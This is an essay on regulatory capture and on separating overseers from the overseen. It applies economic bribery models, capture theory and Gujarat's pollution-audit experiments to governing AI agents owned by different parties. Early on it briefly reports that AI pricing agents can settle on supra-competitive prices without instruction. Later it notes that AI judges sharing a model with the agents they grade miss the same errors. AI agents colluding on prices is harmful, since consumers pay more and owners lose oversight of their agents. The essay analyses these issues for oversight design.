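# Separating overseers from the overseen in the governance of AI agents: the proposal and its human precedents

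## What capture is and what separation is meant to prevent

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer's decisions come to serve those it oversees instead of the public or whoever else set it up. A common remedy is structural separation, which puts the overseer and the overseen in different institutions, with different tasks, superiors or funds. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from human institutions such as audit firms, nuclear regulators and bank supervisors. Separation now also appears in proposals for governing AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task, act through software tools, observe the outcome and try again. In one such proposal, Ruan and Zhang's *AgentCity* (2026), agents make the rules, software carries them out and humans judge whether an agent broke them.

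### Agents with several owners

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let copies of its Claude model trade its employees' belongings. For *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what price. The company turned the answers into instructions for one agent per person and gave each agent $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

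Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel, and in two of them each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Participants did not notice the difference, and rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 and of Haiku deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

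People who lose without noticing do not complain, so a market like this cannot rely on complaints to reveal its faults. Somebody has to look for them, and it is not obvious who. The candidates include each agent's owner, the firm that runs the market, another AI agent and an outside body. Anthropic says that policy and legal frameworks for agents that transact on people's behalf do not yet exist.

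Project Deal was a pilot among colleagues. The traders had separate interests, but a single company ran the market, wrote the instructions and supplied every model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, sorts deployments by the minimum governance that any two agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can reach all of them. Under federated governance, several organisations each govern their own agents and none governs the whole, but all accept shared rules, set either by agreement among themselves or by a mediating party such as a marketplace. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority, and the only common rules are those that participants choose to adopt.

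Multi-party governance means rules and oversight for AI agents that belong to several owners, none of whom controls the whole system. It covers the federated tier and any part of the open tier that has rules. Commerce between agents with different owners was only partly developed in mid-2026. For example, agents from the firm Pactum negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, but Reid and colleagues note that the suppliers' negotiators are still human.

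An owner has less oversight and control when its agents deal with agents that belong to others. Its logs, identity records and monitoring cover only its own systems, and it cannot reverse a binding commitment on its own. It may also no longer want to monitor its agents. Reid and colleagues discuss pricing agents that settle on prices above the competitive level without any owner telling them to, a pattern that researchers have produced in simulation. Most agent failures hurt the organisation that deployed the agent, but in this case the organisation gains and consumers pay higher prices. So there is a case for an overseer that is independent of all the traders, and its value depends on its remaining independent.

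### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of capture theory in 1971, arguing that established firms obtain regulation and use it to keep competitors out. They succeed because a small group with much at stake organises more easily than a large, scattered public.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, accept that capture is real but think that scholars and commentators diagnose it far too readily. They attribute this partly to Stigler's method of inferring a regulation's original purpose from its effects. By their definition, capture occurs when an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, either in the law or in how officials apply it. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book in New Rambler Review, quotes this definition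 and the editors' complaint that most people who allege capture never try to establish a specific causal claim.

The standard is demanding, and some well-known evidence fails it. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would grow more inclined with age "to take the business and railroad view of things". Later writers repeatedly cited the letter as proof that the railroads had captured their regulator, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it is evidence only of what one interested party expected to happen. They apply the same standard to a claim that the economist W. Kip Viscusi made a century later about American limits on cotton dust in workplaces. Large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had complied, and Viscusi attributed this to the cost of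 compliance, which kept newcomers out. He may be right, but inertia, the many points at which Congress or a president can block a change in the law, or public support would also have kept the limits in place.

The public interest is the hardest part of the definition to specify. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter of the same book, examines the American banking agencies that loosened one rule after another before the crash of 2007–2009. Kwak stops short of calling them captured, because a bad outcome does not prove that the policy was bad when officials chose it, and because deregulation had respectable arguments behind it at the time. In ProMarket, Carpenter has suggested taking the public interest from the statutes that a legislature has passed and asking how far industry has pulled policy away from them. Capture then becomes a matter of degree, from weak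 to strong. A private market of AI agents has no statute of its own, so the nearest equivalent is the agreement that the owners signed. If that agreement is vague about what the overseer is for, nobody will be able to show that the overseer has drifted from it.

### Three routes to capture

The material route to capture is through money and jobs. An agency may depend on the firms it regulates for funding, firms may support legislators who then pressure the agency, and officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. Kwak's worst example among the banking agencies is the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings institutions and seemed to attract fee-paying "customers" with the promise of lax treatment. An overseer that keeps quiet in return for such a benefit has made a side deal with the party it oversees.

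Capture can also happen through information, when an overseer whom nobody has paid off fails because what it knows comes from the people it watches. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who describes how American agencies must take every submission into account, which lets an interest group bury them in complicated material. Nicholas Bagley, another legal scholar Kwak cites, adds that an agency acting in good faith may lack the means to read an industry's information sceptically. Sheer presence matters too, and in early 2011 Gary Gensler, who then chaired the American derivatives regulator, estimated that large institutions and corporations accounted for more than 90 per cent of the 475 meetings of the previous five months.

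Kwak's own contribution is the cultural route, on which the overseer comes to share the outlook of the overseen without being bribed or misinformed. He describes three ways in which this happens. Regulators trust people whom they see as members of their own group, they defer to people of high status, and they hesitate to disappoint people whom they meet regularly. For each he draws on experiments:

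- Participants whom researchers sort into groups on some trivial basis give more money to members of their own group.
- Players whom researchers label "stars", supposedly for their answers to a trivia quiz but in effect at random, receive better offers in a bargaining game.
- The productivity of a supermarket cashier depends on that of the colleagues directly behind her, who can see her work, but not if their shifts rarely overlap.

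None of these people were regulators, and Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided a policy. By the standard of Carpenter and Moss, then, his account identifies a plausible mechanism but leaves open whether it decided any particular policy. He still gives a reason to take it seriously, which is that a better offer would sway a regulator who sides with an industry for gain, but not one who has absorbed the industry's view of the world and probably cannot say where that view came from.

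In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for the same routes in AI policymaking. They held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024, none with people then working for developers of general-purpose AI. Experts in 15 of the interviews pointed to agenda-setting, steering policymakers towards some problems and away from others. Direct lobbying came up in 13, influence over academic research in ten, the selective release or withholding of information in nine, and the status of executives and technical experts in seven. Only four named donations and gifts as important at the time. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority worried about weak regulation or none, and only three brought up Stigler's concern that firms would use rules against their competitors.

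This is early evidence about perceptions. Wei and colleagues showed each interviewee a table of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, so the counts partly reflect what people recognised on a list. No authority in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts had no enforcement record to judge. Still, interviewees mentioned information and agenda-setting much more often than gifts, and a ban on gifts would not address either.

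### Where to put the overseer

All of these routes need some contact or dependence between overseer and overseen, so separation looks like an answer. Placement by proximity puts an oversight role in the institution where the overseen work, as when a teacher marks her own class's final examination. Placement by function puts the role in the institution whose general task is that kind of oversight, as when an examination board marks the papers from every school. Many companies already apply a more modest version of separation internally, dividing duties so that no single actor can both initiate and approve a consequential action. Reid and colleagues list this among the habits of human organisations that carry over to AI agents.

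The teacher is a reasonable choice because she knows her pupils and will notice if a weak one hands in a brilliant paper. Kwak likewise allows that the close relationships behind cultural capture help regulators and firms share information and cooperate. Separation therefore has drawbacks, and whether it is worthwhile depends on which of at least four kinds of closeness it removes.

When an overseer and those it oversees belong to the same organisation, one superior can overrule or reassign both. Our teacher, for example, answers to a head whose reputation depends on the school's results. Moving the marking to an examination board puts it outside the head's control.

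An overseer and the institution it oversees may be formally separate but have the same payer, or one may pay the other. If schools can choose their board and pay its fees, a strict board loses business to a lenient one. The Office of Thrift Supervision had this problem even though it was a federal agency, entirely distinct from the institutions it regulated.

Overseers may work in the same place as the people they oversee. The main regulator of a large American bank typically stations some of its staff on the bank's premises. Kwak describes a 2010 visit by the team setting up a new federal bureau for consumer protection. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Overseers may also come from the same towns as the people they oversee. Kwak quotes an employee of the agency that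 inspected offshore oil platforms from Lake Charles, Louisiana, who said that almost all of its inspectors had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected and had worked for oil companies on the same platforms.

The overseer and the overseen may also share the same knowledge, because they trained in the same theories, rely on the same data or, in the case of AI agents, run on the same model. Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another. Reid and colleagues warn that such a judge loses its value if it makes the same errors as the system it grades, or rates it too favourably. Separate ownership does not prevent this, because organisations tend to buy from the same commercial providers, and an owner cannot see which model a counterparty uses unless the shared rules require disclosure. Two agents with different owners and payers could therefore miss the same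 problems, and an organisation chart would not reveal this.

Preventing one kind of closeness between overseers and the overseen may make the others matter more. Kwak suggests that where bribes and similar inducements become illegal, difficult or public, an industry will rely more on cultural influence. Placement by function determines which organisation an overseer belongs to, but whoever applies the rule still has to decide who pays the overseer, where it works and, if it is an AI agent, whose model it runs on.

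## Why dividing oversight can make side deals harder

Economists have modelled one form of capture in detail, the side deal, in which the overseen party pays an overseer to stay silent. In these models, the argument for separation is that paying off two overseers can cost more than paying off one.

### The price of one overseer's silence

Jean Tirole's basic model, from 1986, has three parties. A principal, such as a government or a company's owner, wants a task done. An agent, such as a regulated firm, carries it out and knows things the principal does not, such as how little the work really costs. A supervisor watches the agent on the principal's behalf and sometimes finds proof of what the agent knows. The supervisor cannot forge this proof but can hide it, so when he reports finding nothing, the principal cannot tell whether that is true.

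The agent wants the proof to stay hidden and can offer the supervisor part of what it gains. A flat salary does not prevent this, since the supervisor keeps his salary either way. The principal has to pay the supervisor a reward for the evidence itself that exceeds what the bribe is worth to him.

The numbers in this example are invented and are not part of Tirole's model. Suppose hiding a violation is worth 100 to the agent, so it will pay up to 100 for silence. Middlemen and concealment use up 40% of any bribe, so the overseer can receive at most 60. If the reward for reporting is 50, the agent can pay 90, the overseer receives 54, and both gain by hiding the violation. If the reward is above 60, the agent would have to pay more than the silence is worth to outbid it.

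In *Multiregulation and Development*, the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont (2000) writes k for the fraction of a bribe that reaches the overseer. Good controls on corruption, scruples among officials and difficulty in handing over money all lower k. Most models assume a value for k, but in *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort derive how much of the bribe is lost. They find that the loss depends on the size of the stake and the accuracy of the supervision, among other things.

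Preventing bribery is expensive even if nobody pays a bribe. In a model by Laffont and Mathieu Meleu, a government buys a public good from a monopoly whose costs may be low or high. A low-cost firm that passes for a high-cost one keeps the difference on every unit. If its true cost is 8 a unit and the government pays 10 for each of 50 units, the firm keeps 100. The government can reduce this gain, and with it the reward it owes the regulator, by ordering less from any firm that claims high costs. At 40 units the gain falls to 80 and the necessary reward to 48, but the public also gets fewer units from firms whose costs really are high. Laffont and Meleu conclude that consumers and the firm both lose from the precautions against capture, and that only the regulator gains.

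An agent may also pay the supervisor to stop looking, which leaves no evidence for the principal to reward. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this possibility to Tirole's model and find that the principal can ignore it when monitoring costs little and is likely to uncover evidence.

### Paying off two overseers

Now suppose that a second overseer holds the same evidence, the two cannot bargain with each other, and the principal rewards only the first to report. Either overseer can expose the violation, so the agent has to bribe both. If it splits its 100 into two bribes of 50, each is worth 30 to the overseer who receives it, so a reward above 30 is enough to prevent the deal. At a reward of 40, for example, each overseer would want at least 67 to stay silent, and the agent would have to spend about 133 to protect a gain of 100.

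The saving depends on rewarding only the first overseer to report and on keeping the two apart. If the principal rewarded both, it would owe each a little over 30, as much in total as it would have paid one overseer working alone. If the two acted as one bloc, they would weigh a single reward against the whole bribe of 100, which is worth 60 to them jointly, so the reward needed would return to 60.

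According to Laffont, separation has this advantage because an overseer who reports a violation does not care that the report destroys his colleague's chance of a bribe. A single overseer with both jobs would count that lost chance as his own loss.

The same indifference can make separation look harmful. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1993 that officials who each demand a bribe without regard to what the others demand together take too much, which makes decentralised corruption worse than centralised corruption. Laffont replies that this argument leaves out the government's response, since a government that knows its regulators cannot coordinate can set their rewards to take advantage of that.

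### What each overseer knows

Both overseers in the example held all the evidence. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, studied regulators who each have only part of it. They divide the tasks and the means of monitoring among several regulators, any of whom might put private gain before the public interest. *The Regulation of Interdependent Markets*, a later paper on a related problem, describes the firm in their model as having private information about several pieces of its activity.

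A regulator who sees only one piece of the information does not know exactly what his silence is worth to the firm, because that can depend on what the other regulators have found. Suppose that hiding one document is worth 100 to the firm if a second document also stays hidden, but only 40 if the second comes out. A regulator who sees both documents can always ask for the most the firm will pay, but one who sees only the first has to ask for 40 to be certain that the firm will accept. With the same losses as before, that bribe is worth 24 to him, so a reward above 24 is worth more.

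Laffont and Martimort state their result for safe offers like this, which the firm accepts whatever its characteristics. A bolder regulator might ask for 100 and risk a refusal. If he thinks the second document has an even chance of staying hidden, this gamble is worth 30 to him on average, so the reward must exceed 30. His partial knowledge still limits the side deal, but less than it does when he makes a safe offer.

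Laffont and Meleu's model, related to the 1999 one but distinct from it, shows where the saving comes from. Two regulators investigate the same firm, and each may find proof that it is overcharging. Suppose four outcomes are equally likely: both find proof, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. A single regulator with both sources of evidence would find proof in three quarters of cases. With the figures above, he would need 60 each time he found it, or 45 per case on average.

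With two regulators, the government can keep both honest by paying 60 to one who reports alone and nothing when both report. A regulator who finds proof does not know whether his colleague has found it too. If the colleague has, he will report it, so the firm has no reason to bribe anyone. If the colleague has nothing, reporting earns 60, as much as the best bribe is worth. So the regulator never gains by hiding the proof. The government pays 60 in half of all cases, or 30 on average.

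In general, let V be what the firm gains from concealment, p11 the probability that both regulators find proof, and p12 and p21 the probabilities that only the first or only the second does. The expected cost of keeping the regulators honest is then

- (p11 + p12 + p21) × kV with one regulator, and
- (p12 + p21) × kV with two.

The difference is p11 × kV, so the saving comes entirely from cases in which both regulators find the same proof. If they always found it together, preventing bribery would cost nothing. This gives a government a reason to pay for work that looks redundant. But the more the regulators' findings overlap, the less often the second finds something the first missed. Overlap also doesn't help with violations that both miss, and such shared misses are a particular risk if the overseers are AI agents built on the same model.

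The lower cost also depends on each regulator deciding whether to take a bribe before he learns what his colleague has found. Otherwise the firm can divide its money between them whenever both have proof. The government has to pay each of them 30 in those cases, and the average cost goes back up to 45.

### When the overseers make a deal of their own

These arguments, including Laffont's own, assume that separated regulators will not collude with each other, which he calls their "major weakness". If the regulators collude perfectly, the government is in the same position as it was with one regulator. Laffont's partial answer is that a government has some control over what information each regulator receives. Regulators who are unsure what the other has seen will find it harder to agree on a joint price, so some of the benefit of separation can remain. He also warns against having overseers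 supervise each other, because each can then stay silent in return for the other's silence.

Separation may be hardest to maintain where it is most valuable. Laffont and Meleu expected public money to be costlier to raise and bribes to be harder to detect in developing countries. Both conditions increase the saving from a second regulator. But the weak controls that allow a firm to bribe a regulator also make it easier for two regulators to conspire, and a poor country can less easily afford the extra salary. Laffont and Meleu could not say whether the larger saving outweighs these difficulties.

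The paper also mentions an argument that specialised regulators are easier to bribe. If specialisation raised the fraction of a bribe that reaches an overseer from 0.6 to 0.8, the reward needed for two separate overseers in the first example would rise from 30 to 40, still less than the 60 needed for one general overseer.

Laffont and Meleu also assume that evidence is hard, meaning that an overseer cannot invent a violation. This assumption rules out extortion, but real overseers may not satisfy it. An overseer who could invent a violation could threaten to report an innocent agent unless the agent paid, and a generous reward for reporting would make the threat more credible.

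So far we have assumed that the principal wants the violation exposed. Laffont and Meleu drop this assumption in a final version of their model, in which the majority group of voters decides how to organise regulation. Voters who share in the firm's profits choose separate regulators less often than voters who do not. The people who can divide oversight may therefore benefit from leaving it undivided.

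### What separation costs

The principal pays the reward only when there is something to report, but always pays the second overseer's salary. In the example with shared evidence, separation saves 30 per violation. If one case in ten involves a violation, the saving is 3 per case, and a second overseer who costs more than 3 per case is not worth hiring for this purpose. Higher stakes increase the saving but need not increase the salary. In *Corruption and optimal regulation under common agency*, Hemsley (2016) also finds that separating regulators is optimal when the projects they regulate are large.

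Separate overseers can also interfere with each other's work. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, models two regulators who act one after the other. They leave the firm with less profit from its private information than a single regulator would, but they also make the allocation of resources less efficient. Laffont describes a similar problem among national regulators of the same firm, each of whom tries to reimburse less of the firm's costs than the others do. He considers it an empirical question whether the better incentives make up for the lost coordination.

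A second overseer also changes how often honest mistakes lead to wrong decisions. Laffont draws here on Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz's work on project approval. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly rejects a tenth of good projects and wrongly accepts a tenth of bad ones, independently of the other. If both must approve, only 1 per cent of bad projects pass, but 19 per cent of good ones are rejected. If either can approve, 1 per cent of good projects are rejected and 19 per cent of bad ones pass. Requiring both approvals is better when bad projects are common and cause large losses. It also makes bribery harder, because an agent with a bad project has to win over both reviewers.

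Distance can also deprive an overseer of information. Someone who works alongside the overseen may notice early signs of trouble and step in before harm occurs, while an outsider may learn of the problem only from its results. For example, a teacher who marks her own pupils' work has this advantage over an examination board.

However, division sometimes produces more information. Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole showed in 1999 why it can help to give the two sides of a question to different investigators, as a court does with opposing lawyers. Suppose an investigator is rewarded only through the decision his evidence leads to. Once he has found a reason to approve a project, he has no incentive to look for a reason to reject it, since finding one would cancel his reward. A second investigator, whose reward depends on rejection, will look for one. Laffont points out that this argument, too,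 fails if the investigators collude.

### Giving a public interest group a seat

In *Tripartism*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that the conditions that help regulators and firms learn to cooperate also encourage capture and corruption. Standard precautions include rotating officials, limiting their discretion and giving each agency several industries to regulate. All of these hamper cooperation; a regulator who will soon move on, for example, has little reason to build trust with a firm. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore looked for a remedy that would not require keeping the regulator at a distance.

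They propose bringing in a public interest group as a third party with full standing. It would see the information the regulator sees, sit in on the negotiations and be able to take enforcement action itself. In the bribery example, the agent would have one more party to pay off. A group that cares about enforcement for its own sake might also refuse any sum the agent could afford, and the principal would not need to pay the group a reward.

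Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that some forms of capture are desirable, so they must mean something broader by "capture" than turning regulation against the public interest. Reiss (2012), a legal scholar, likewise points out that industry can help regulators avoid harmful side effects, and treats the question of when close relationships between them serve the public as an empirical one. If an inspector overlooks a trivial breach and the firm fixes a serious hazard in return, the public may be better off. A group that takes part in the negotiations could object to a bad bargain of this kind and let a good one stand.

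Much then depends on the group. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, model a weaker version of the idea, in which a public hearing gives advocacy groups a chance to change a rule proposed by a regulator who may side with industry. Which of two possible mandates for the regulator is better depends partly on how effective these groups are. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* criticizes Ayres and Braithwaite for taking too little account of the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and its author doubts that their proposals would serve the general welfare.

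*Empowering Stakeholders*, a law article, sets out narrow conditions under which collaborative regulation can succeed. The issue should be local, the groups involved should be willing to cooperate, and the mainstream groups that the regulation protects must be able to keep fringe groups out. That last condition is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a watchdog, since the group that refuses a comfortable settlement may be the one others regard as fringe.

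### Formal independence

American lawyers usually call an agency independent when the president cannot dismiss its leaders at will. Rachel Barkow argued in *Insulating Agencies* that this view is too narrow if the aim is to prevent capture. Protection from the president does little to stop an industry that is better organised than the public from influencing the agency in other ways. She identifies five other design features that can offset this pressure, including the agency's source of funding and limits on the jobs its officials may take before and after their service. Metzger (2011), reviewing Barkow's article and another on the subject in *Designing Agency Independence*, observes that the right structure depends on what the agency should be independent from.

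The bribery models help explain why these details matter. A future job can work as a bribe that loses very little of its value in the transfer, since taking it is usually legal and nobody has to hide the money. It may not even require an explicit offer, if officials can see which of their predecessors went on to good positions. Two regulators in separate agencies who hope to work for the same firm also don't need to bargain with each other, because each can decide alone that silence is better for his career. A reward for reporting may be large enough to outweigh a cash bribe but too small to outweigh a second career.

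Barkow's advice is most useful to people designing a new agency. Nicholas Bagley responded in *Agency Hygiene* (2010) that it leaves open what to do about an agency an industry has already captured. Congress could rebuild the agency along her lines, but Bagley thinks the wait could be very long. In the meantime, politicians need good information about how the capture works and the will to act on it. An industry with enough influence to capture an agency may well be able to weaken that will.

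### Capture without a bargain

In all of these models the overseer recognises a violation and then decides whether to sell his silence. Cultural capture, which Engstrom (2013) contrasts with the classic account based on material stakes, involves no such decision. A regulator who shares the industry's outlook may see nothing to report, and then a reward for reporting has no effect on him. Adding a second overseer helps only if he does not share that outlook.

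The models also leave out reliance on industry for data, which the Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016) treats as a weakness that interest groups can exploit. The agent in the bribery example had to pay the overseers because they already had the evidence. If their only evidence comes from the agent's own reports, the agent can leave the violation out without paying anyone, and two overseers who rely on the same reports will both miss it.

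## Auditors in Gujarat: who chooses and pays the overseer

The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat has too few inspectors to gather all its own evidence, so it also relies on reports from private auditors. These auditors work for separate firms, but before 2015 the plants they audited normally chose and paid them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in which about half the plants in two industrial regions could no longer choose or pay their auditors.

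### An audit market with strict rules

*Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by the research funder 3ie, which supported the experiment, traces the audits to 1995, when farmers sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping effluent into an irrigation canal. In response, the Gujarat High Court required highly polluting plants to submit an independent audit every year, in addition to inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to both the plant and the board.

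The court set rules to keep the auditors honest. The four members of an audit team need scientific or engineering degrees, and the board recertifies them every two years. A team may audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board can decertify an auditor who files false reports. It can also close a plant that files no report and have its water and electricity cut off.

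Even so, the board, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. The board reviewed them mostly as a formality. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, and plants under the old system paid 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. At such prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, so they may have had no evidence to hide, unlike the supervisor in Tirole's model.

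A plant could shop around for an auditor known to be lenient and pay only for a favourable report. Auditors who reported violations risked losing business to those who did not. The three-year limit forced plants to change auditors but let them choose the next one, so auditors still had a financial incentive to be lenient.

### What the experiment changed

The sample consisted of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Random selection placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

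- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool of research money. This was enough to pay for proper measurements and leave a small profit, and it did not depend on the result.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges never audited this class of plant themselves.
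- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading, or back-check, from the auditor's reading for each pollutant. They divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely they varied. They averaged the scores for water and air separately, then took the mean of the two averages. Auditors scored zero if they agreed exactly with the back-checks and below zero if their readings were too low.

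Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants still under the old rules. The researchers did not warn the auditors at these plants or pass the results to the board. About six months after the last audits, they measured emissions at plants in both groups.

### False reports and real emissions

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney gas. According to the back-checks, only 41 per cent did. Suspiciously, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19 per cent of the back-checks.

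The auditors' readings bunched but the back-checks did not, so Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were inventing readings. Bunching alone would not prove this, since plants might clean up just enough to comply, or industry might have persuaded the state to set the limit where most plants could barely meet it, which would itself be a form of capture. But in either case the back-checks would have bunched too.

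Across all the pollutants, 29 per cent of the audit readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors still shaded some readings. At plants under the new rules, 39 per cent of their particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the back-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new rules. The difference therefore did not come simply from better auditors replacing worse ones. Cultural capture cannot easily explain it either, because an auditor would carry the industry's outlook to every plant. The auditors could evidently measure pollution properly when they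 had a financial reason to. However, random assignment also separated auditors from clients they knew, so personal loyalty may have contributed to the false reports under the old rules.

The plants responded to the more honest reports by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by the economists' research network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28 per cent. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the estimated fall in air pollution, 0.05, was too small to distinguish from chance.

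The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because the dirtiest plants had the most reason to expect that the board would act on honest reports. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 per cent of cases where readings were more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where they were less than one and a half times the limit.

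The evidence on emissions is weaker than the evidence on reporting because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimated effect from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues believe the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

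### Which change made the difference

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, and their sample was too small to test each change separately. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from stopping plants from choosing and paying their auditors, and how much came from checking the auditors' work.

Duflo and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the changes depended on one another, though the experiment did not test this. In their account, an auditor who was paid more but not back-checked could keep the extra money and report as before, or pass some of it to the plant. Back-checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the measurements.

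The fourth change, pay for accuracy, came a year after the others, so there is some direct evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants at the start of the second year. If nothing else changed at the same time, this suggests the bonus made auditors report more of the pollution they found. Back-checks may also have worked independently. When the colleges began to visit plants under the old rules, auditors who had recently had a reading checked at those plants became more accurate there. No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or central payment.

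The experiment shows that legal separation was not enough to make auditors report truthfully. The auditors already worked for firms separate from the plants, held certificates and could not keep the same client indefinitely, yet they often filed false reports. Most of the false reporting stopped when the plants no longer chose or paid their auditors and somebody checked the results.

Like the second overseer in the bribery models, the back-checker could collude with the first overseer, here the auditor. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the gains might shrink after two years if such collusion began.

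### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but they also needed the agreement of the High Court, which had created the audits, and this took until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to plants at random so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed fee. *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a J-PAL announcement, also said that the auditors' work would be double-checked. But 3ie found that the board had still not introduced repeat measurements at the plants by 2019. Its officials scrutinised the audit reports themselves. They gave no reason for the delay, though 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have contributed.

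Gujarat therefore kept random assignment and fixed fees but left out the back-checks. The experiment did not test that combination. By the researchers' reasoning, it leaves room for a side deal, because a plant can still pay its assigned auditor privately and nobody will repeat the measurements.

Officials in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted widely on versions of the scheme but adopted none, and neither state had a system of outside auditors to build on. In 2025 the national government issued rules for environmental auditors. According to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, the rules provide for assigning auditors at random and bar them from projects in which they have a personal, financial or professional interest. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities*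 (2025) adds that companies may also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave fees to later guidelines. The most important part of the old conflict of interest could therefore return.

Honest audits also need a regulator with the staff and powers to act on them. Mongabay India reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts in India's state pollution boards were vacant, and that the boards often depend on other authorities to close a plant or collect compensation.

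### Who decides which plants to inspect

Random assignment removed a choice that plants had used to their own advantage. The same economists found a much less favourable result when they worked with the same board to test a kind of rule that replaced inspectors' judgement. Such a rule might guard against inspectors becoming lenient with plants they know.

The study covered 960 highly polluting plants in three districts, and J-PAL reports that the researchers randomly chose 481 of them for more frequent inspections. Each of these plants was due one inspection in the first quarter and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. According to J-PAL, the board's own engineers and scientists carried out the inspections but could not choose which plants received the extra visits. The number of inspections more than doubled.

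Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that compliance rose only slightly. They suspect that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. The board reserves its costly penalties largely for extreme polluters, and random visits are less likely to find those plants. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the group with extra visits as in the comparison group.

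Duflo and colleagues then used a statistical model of the board's decisions to estimate how it chose which plants to inspect when it had discretion. They estimated that half the plants would receive less than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This figure comes from the model and not directly from the experiment, but it is consistent with the small gain from the extra visits.

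The two Gujarat studies are easier to reconcile given that the random rule replaced a different party's judgement in each. In the audit experiment, the plants had been choosing their own auditors and had an interest in lenient ones. In the inspection study, the board had been choosing which plants to visit, using its knowledge of them to pursue the worst polluters. That knowledge was an advantage because the board was not using it to protect the plants. A captured board could use the same discretion to keep inspectors away from plants it favoured, and then random visits might do better. Random inspections could also occasionally check the board's choices without replacing them.

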